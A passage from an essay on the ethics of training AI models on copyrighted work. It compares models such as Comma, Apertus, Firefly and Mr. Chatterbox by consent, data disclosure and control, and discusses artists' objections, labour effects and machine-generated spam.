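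Treating each factor as a yes-or-no question gives eight combinations. In the table below, "yes" under consent means that authors gave permission, or that developers didn't need it because the copyright had expired. Provenance is disclosed if outsiders can get the training data or a full account of it. Control is dispersed if anyone can download the weights, even though the developer still decides whether to release a successor.

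Comma is a pair of language models trained on public-domain and openly licensed text. *Introducing talkie* (Willison, 2026) describes talkie, a model trained on English text published before 1931. Anyone can download talkie, but its makers did not release the training data at launch. Adobe trained its image generator, Firefly, largely on its own stock-photo library and does not release the model's weights.

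| Consent | Provenance disclosed | Control | System | A critic's view | A defender's view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Dispersed | Comma | Better made, but it may still cost writers work | Nothing about its making wrongs anyone |
| Yes | Yes | Central | Hypothetical: a closed model with a public list of licensed works | The owner can still cut users off | An ordinary business with willing suppliers |
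| Yes | No | Dispersed | talkie | Nobody can check what its makers say about the data | A missing list harms nobody if the copyrights have expired |
| Yes | No | Central | Adobe Firefly | Contributors agreed to sell pictures, not to train a rival | They accepted the terms, and Adobe pays them |
| No | Yes | Dispersed | Pythia | Authors can prove the wrong but can't undo it | Everyone can inspect and reuse the result |
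| No | Yes | Central | Hypothetical: a closed model with a public list of what it scraped | Admitting to the taking doesn't excuse it | Learning needs no permission, and authors can see the list |
| No | No | Dispersed | Qwen | Free copies don't answer an author who refused | No company can keep the benefits to itself |
| No | No | Central | ChatGPT, Midjourney | All three complaints apply | Competition and wide use justify it |

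Both empty cells are for closed models with fully public sources, probably because publishing a full list of sources would help competitors and people who want to sue.

Pythia and Comma differ mainly in consent. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, released Pythia and helped to build Comma's dataset, and anyone can download either model. An author whose pirated book was used to train Pythia can still object to that use even though the model is open, and nobody has the same complaint against Comma.

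Comma has a public dataset and talkie doesn't, but few people have a stake in talkie's training text, which dates from before 1931. The same difference matters more between Pythia and Qwen, because living authors could discover that Pythia had used their books. As for control, someone who moves from ChatGPT to a downloaded copy of Qwen no longer depends on OpenAI, but the people who wrote the training text gain nothing from the move.

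Shelly Kagan's "The Additive Fallacy" (1988) warns against drawing general conclusions from pairs like these. Killing someone usually seems worse than letting them die, yet a woman defending herself against a murderer is allowed to do either. The same difference can therefore matter in one pair of cases and not in another. Even if disclosure hardly matters for talkie, it may still matter for Qwen.

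### Comma and the Common Pile

In *The Common Pile v0.1*, Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) tested whether training a good language model requires unlicensed text. They collected eight terabytes of text from 30 sources, including research papers, patents, court decisions, computer code, old books, Wikipedia and transcripts of more than a million YouTube videos. They accepted a work only if it was in the public domain or its owner had explicitly allowed anyone to use, change and share it for any purpose. They therefore accepted Creative Commons licences that require credit, but not those that forbid commercial use or altered versions.

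Authors who choose an open licence give permission in advance, as free-software developers do, and may not have had AI in mind. Kandpal and colleagues acknowledge that these authors may not have foreseen AI training, but note that most open licences cover media and formats "whether now known or hereafter devised". Many of the licences also require credit, which the dataset can include but Comma's answers can't.

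False labels were a bigger practical problem. People often repost a work under a licence they had no right to grant. The researchers call this licence laundering, a term Codeberg uses differently. They left out whole collections whose labels they didn't trust, and manually checked the thousand web domains that supplied the most text. Some mistakes probably remain, such as a public-domain government report that quotes a book still in copyright.

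After filtering, 1.8 terabytes remained, or roughly 460 billion tokens at the paper's rate of about four bytes a token. The researchers trained one Comma model on a trillion tokens and another on two trillion, so they had to repeat much of the text, some of it up to 16 times. The table gives average scores on eleven tests of knowledge, reasoning and programming. All the models have seven or eight billion weights.

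| Model | Training text | Tokens | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comma | Permitted | 1 trillion | 54.7 |
| MPT | Unlicensed | 1 trillion | 54.3 |
| Llama 1 | Unlicensed | 1 trillion | 53.4 |
| Comma | Permitted | 2 trillion | 57.4 |
| DeepSeek LLM | Unlicensed | 2 trillion | 58.8 |
| Llama 2 | Unlicensed | 2 trillion | 55.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | Unlicensed | 36 trillion | 71.3 |

Comma does about as well as models of the same size trained on the same amount of text, but those models date from 2023 and early 2024. Qwen3 8B, from 2025, is far ahead of Comma, and today's leading models are far ahead of Qwen3 8B.

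The first Comma model did well on programming but badly on a test of completing everyday descriptions, where it scored 62.6 to Llama 1's 76.2. Kandpal and colleagues point out that the Common Pile contains few personal blogs and little text about hobbies or sport. People write a lot of this kind of text but seldom attach a licence to it.

The researchers also ran a fairer test of the data by training identical small models on 28 billion tokens from each of several datasets. The model trained on Comma's data averaged 40.8. The one trained on the Pile, Pythia's dataset, averaged 39.6, and the one trained on FineWeb, a carefully filtered collection of unlicensed web pages, averaged 43.7. With equal amounts of text, using only permitted data therefore lowered the average score by about three points compared with FineWeb.

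### Apertus and silence as permission

Two Swiss universities and the country's national supercomputing centre released Apertus in 2025, in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion weights. They trained it on 15 trillion tokens in more than 1,800 languages. They could use much more text than Comma's makers because they assumed they had permission unless the owner had objected.

*Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure under the heading "Consent". The team started from web archives covering 2013 to 2024. For the million English-language domains and the million domains in other languages that supplied the most text, it fetched the January 2025 robots.txt file. If the file blocked AI crawlers, the team deleted everything from that site, including pages archived years before the block. If the team found no file, it kept the text. The filtering removed about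 8 percent of the English text and 4 percent of the text in other languages.

Applying refusals to old copies is an improvement on datasets such as CommonPool, which kept directing people to sites that had since withdrawn. But it is still an opt-out, and the team may have missed refusals on blogs too small to be among the two million domains. In the table of eight cases, Apertus belongs beside Pythia if authors have to give consent, or beside Comma if it is enough that they didn't refuse.

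The team also tried to stop the model from memorising its sources. They left a small share of tokens out of the error calculation, so the model was never trained to reproduce a complete passage. In tests, this largely prevented word-for-word recall, even of passages that had appeared 128 times during training.

On tests of general language understanding, the larger Apertus model averaged 67.5, about the same as Llama 3.1 70B (67.3) and slightly below Qwen2.5 72B (69.8). On factual knowledge it scored 58.9, far below Llama's 66.7 and Qwen's 72.5. The opt-outs are unlikely to explain all of that gap, since they removed less than a tenth of the text. OLMo 2, which also has public training data, scored 62.0 on the same factual tests with less than half as many weights. Hernández-Cano and colleagues note that Apertus, unlike most of its rivals, had not gone through a further stage of training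 that is known to help with mathematics and programming.

A new version of Apertus came out in July 2026. Swiss AI's *Apertus v1.5 8B* describes the model's performance as comparable to that of other models of similar size. Outside assessments are less favourable. Swissinfo's *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* quotes one specialist who says the first version was about two years behind the best American models when it launched, and another who finds the new version still behind other open-weight models at multi-step tasks. Liip, a digital agency in Zurich, compared the new version with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna on 20 questions. Luna won six, Apertus won two, and they tied on the other 12.

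Apertus is good enough for some work. The canton of Ticino has decided to use it to translate administrative documents, and a Basel newsroom uses it to search years of parliamentary transcripts. EPFL's *Apertus 1.5* (2026) quotes one of the project's leaders as saying that it "is not about competing with frontier models from private companies". People without suitable hardware can use Apertus through Public AI's chat service, which requires no account (*With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland*, 2026).

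Apertus also shows that disclosure is a matter of degree. The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) in Dublin grades the training data summaries that EU law requires. AIAL's *Apertus v1.5* (2026) gives the new version's summary full marks for public datasets but about 2 percent for scraped data, because the developers state that they used crawlers but give no details. The summary scored 54 percent for transparency overall. An engineer can inspect the project's datasets and code, but an ordinary blogger will learn little from the summary about how the crawlers worked.

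Authors can ask the Apertus team to remove their work. The team then updates its filters, releases new weights at least twice a year and advises everyone to download them. This is sensible, since nobody can recall published weights, but it works only if people replace their old copies.

### Firefly and Mr. Chatterbox

Adobe launched its image generator Firefly in March 2023 and advertised it as safe for commercial use. The company trained the first version on Adobe Stock pictures, openly licensed work and work whose copyright had expired. People who sold pictures through Adobe Stock had accepted terms that let Adobe use those pictures to develop new products. Some had accepted the terms years before image generators existed, and complained that they could not opt out. Adobe began paying contributors a bonus that September.

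If the illustrator had sold drawings through Adobe Stock in 2015, Adobe would have had her legal permission but not her informed consent, so the table's "yes" for Firefly is generous.

In April 2024 Bloomberg reported that about 5 percent of the images used to train Adobe's Firefly were AI-generated, some of them by Midjourney. Contributors had uploaded these images to Adobe Stock, which accepted them. Adobe contrasted Firefly with models trained on scraped images, but a small part of Firefly's training data came from Midjourney, which was trained on scraped images.

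Adobe mentions hundreds of millions of training images but publishes neither a list of them nor the model's size, so nobody can compare Firefly with other models of its size. Firefly is commercially successful, but in 2025 Adobe began offering image models from Google and OpenAI in the Firefly app, which suggests that its own model didn't meet every customer's needs.

Mr. Chatterbox is a much smaller model, which Trip Venturella trained on 28,035 British Library books published between 1837 and 1899. Willison (2026), in *Mr. Chatterbox is a (weak) Victorian-era ethically trained model*, found it charming but "pretty terrible" because it rarely gave a useful answer. For example, it recommended grace and vivacity when he asked about good topics for dinner.

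Mr. Chatterbox has about 340 million weights and was trained on 2.93 billion tokens. A well-known rule of thumb is to train on 20 tokens per weight, or about 7 billion tokens for a model of this size. Willison guesses that a useful conversational model would need at least four times as much text as Mr. Chatterbox had. talkie, which has 13 billion weights, was trained on 260 billion tokens, exactly 20 per weight, so old books can supply enough text for a much larger model. Neither model can provide much information about the present.

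Mr. Chatterbox was also trained on some modern text. Venturella tried to teach it conversation from plays by Oscar Wilde and George Bernard Shaw, but they contained too few usable exchanges, so he had Anthropic's Claude Haiku and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini write sample conversations for it. Willison, who learned of this after publishing his review, thinks it weakens the claim that the model learned nothing from after 1899.

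All four projects relied, to different degrees, on other AI models. Firefly's training data included Midjourney images, and Mr. Chatterbox's included sentences written by two chatbots. The Apertus team used Alibaba's Qwen3 to judge which answers best followed its charter. Kandpal and colleagues refused to train on text written by AI, but they transcribed their videos with Whisper, an OpenAI model whose training data isn't public. Using another model to transcribe or judge matters less than copying its style. Still, a critic who objects to even indirect reliance on unlicensed work would have to reject all four.

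### Whether capable models need unlicensed work

In evidence published in January 2024, OpenAI told a committee of Britain's House of Lords that nobody could train today's leading models without copyrighted material. This doesn't establish the disputed claim that capable models need work whose owners haven't agreed to its use. Much of the Common Pile is also in copyright, but the copyright owners allow anyone to use it.

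If "capable" means useful, the claim is false. The larger-budget Comma model scores slightly higher than Llama 2, which many companies built products on in 2023. Apertus is also in daily use, but it is evidence against the claim only if an opt-out counts as consent.

The claim is more plausible for the leading models, mainly because they are trained on much more text. Qwen3 was trained on 36 trillion tokens, nearly 80 times the amount of distinct text used to train Comma, and Kandpal and colleagues know of no larger collection of openly licensed text. About half of the Common Pile dates from 2020 or later, so the supply of such text is growing, but it is unlikely to grow eightyfold soon. A developer who wanted permission for as much text as Qwen3 used would have to buy most of it.

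No one has seriously tried to build a leading model using only data they had permission to use. Comma's makers relied on free data, and the companies that could afford licences on the necessary scale have mostly trained on scraped data. The comparison with Qwen3 doesn't isolate the effect of the data, because Qwen3 also had 18 times as much training as the larger-budget Comma run. When Kandpal and colleagues held the amount of training constant, the difference was small. The evidence therefore shows that requiring permission currently makes a leading model harder to build, but not that it makes one impossible.

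### What fifteen artists said

Some critics would still object to a new image generator that was as good as any other, even if every artist in its training data had freely agreed, the sources were public, and anyone could run it at home.

Taylor, Mire and colleagues (2026), in *I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender*, help to explain why. Between March and May 2024, they interviewed 15 self-identified queer artists in the United States for about an hour each. They recruited participants through Reddit and Twitter and gave each a $25 gift card. The group included a game developer, fan fiction writers, a potter and a man who crochets. Those who gave their age were between 20 and 33, and only one participant earned a living mainly from art.

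The researchers invited people with both positive and negative views. Nine of the 15 participants disliked generative AI, four were neutral and two liked it. Eight had never used it. As the interviews went on, the questions narrowed to what people valued in art. Two researchers then sorted the answers into themes, which the team interpreted using the work of the queer theorist José Esteban Muñoz. The group was too small and self-selected to show how common a view is, and the interviews predate today's models. But long conversations are good for showing how one person's reasons fit together, which surveys rarely do.

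Consent mattered to these artists. Several described training as theft, and the potter no longer puts work online. A fan artist compared training to tracing. Fan communities condemn tracing another artist's picture without permission but accept tracing a template that an artist has posted for that purpose. The fan artist thought a model trained on a consensual dataset would be more ethical. Another participant agreed that asking permission would make the technology feel "a lot more ethical", but still worried that people would use it to make pornographic or insulting pictures.

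### Complaints that survive repair

The artists' most common remaining worry was about work, and most worried for other people, since few lived off their own art. One expected managers to allow two days for a job that used to take a week. This worry doesn't depend on where the training data came from. In "The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment" (2024), Xiang Hui, Oren Reshef and Luofeng Zhou found that writers on a large online freelance marketplace got about 2 percent fewer jobs and earned about 5 percent less a month after ChatGPT appeared. The models available then were much weaker than today's.

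Output that takes little effort to produce also causes trouble by its volume. Willison quotes a definition of slop in *345 posts tagged “ai-ethics”* as "something that takes more human effort to consume than it took to produce". In March 2026 Jazzband, a volunteer group that maintained Python software, announced it was closing. It had let everyone who joined change the code directly, and its founder said that was no longer safe with so many machine-written contributions, of which only one in ten met projects' standards. Some science-fiction magazines have stopped taking open submissions for a similar reason.

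Getting consent to use training data wouldn't reduce this spam, and decentralised control may make it worse, since no company can cut off a spammer who runs a model at home.

The complaint about ties between people is harder to measure. Many of the artists Taylor and colleagues interviewed make things as gifts, or found friends through fan art. They felt that generated pictures cut art off from the person who made it. They also described growing suspicion. People accuse artists of using AI, sometimes wrongly, so some artists now film themselves drawing to prove they did the work. Programmers have a similar complaint. A contributor to Django, a widely used web framework, calls it demoralising for reviewers to find they are talking to "a facade of a human". A fully licensed model would cause just as much suspicion, though honest labels might help.

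Finally, some people simply dislike machine-made art. Several of the artists said it lacks a soul. Yet a few enjoyed the strange pictures that early generators made, and one fan artist thought they were better art than today's polished ones because nobody could have mistaken them for a person's work. An embroiderer didn't object to machine embroidery, since people who sell it don't pretend to have sewn it by hand. Part of the dislike is therefore about imitation and deceit, and the rest is taste. Taste is a good reason for a convention or a magazine to refuse generated pictures, but it doesn't show that whoever made them wronged anyone.

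### Whether consent was ever the main objection

Defenders of AI can reply that if critics would still reject the generator with all three problems fixed, then consent, provenance and control were never what bothered them. A commenter in *Apertus*, a Lemmy discussion of the Swiss model, recalls that nearly everyone online in the 2000s and 2010s wanted weaker copyright law, and wonders what became of that attitude.

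Permission makes some difference even to one critic who says that copyright isn't the point. *Comparing Generative AI to the Steam Engine*, an essay by someone who has pirated many books, films and games, discusses a model that credits authors and has their permission. The writer thinks that artists who rely heavily on copyright are being somewhat hypocritical, and that the real problems are that companies abuse artists and that generated pictures crowd out other work in the places where people go to find art. But the writer finds partial use of AI a harder question if the model is "ethically trained", and accepts some such uses, including certain kinds of voice synthesis.

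The better answer to the defenders is that several wrongs can exist at once. Someone who still objects after a developer obtains consent may also have minded the lack of consent. One of the artists felt guilty about having once asked ChatGPT to explain something, and gave two reasons, that artists had lost their jobs to AI and that its makers had trained it without consent. Either reason might have been enough for her. A fair test of whether consent matters to someone is whether they object less once a developer has obtained it, and at least two of the artists did.

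However, complaints add up only if each has some force of its own, so distaste for machine-made pictures can't strengthen a weak case for theft. Critics must also avoid counting the same harm twice. Goetze's account of labour theft already includes artists' lost opportunities, so someone who accepts it can't add lost commissions as a separate wrong of the same size.

The complaints are also against different people. The complaint about lack of consent is against the developer. The complaint about lost work is at least partly against employers, or against a government that does little for people whose trades disappear, and one of the artists thought nobody would be discussing it if artists didn't need to sell their work to live. Spam is mostly the fault of whoever sends it. If a client replaces the illustrator with a generator, she can ask her government for support, and if the generator was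 trained on her drawings against her wishes, she can also demand compensation from its developer.
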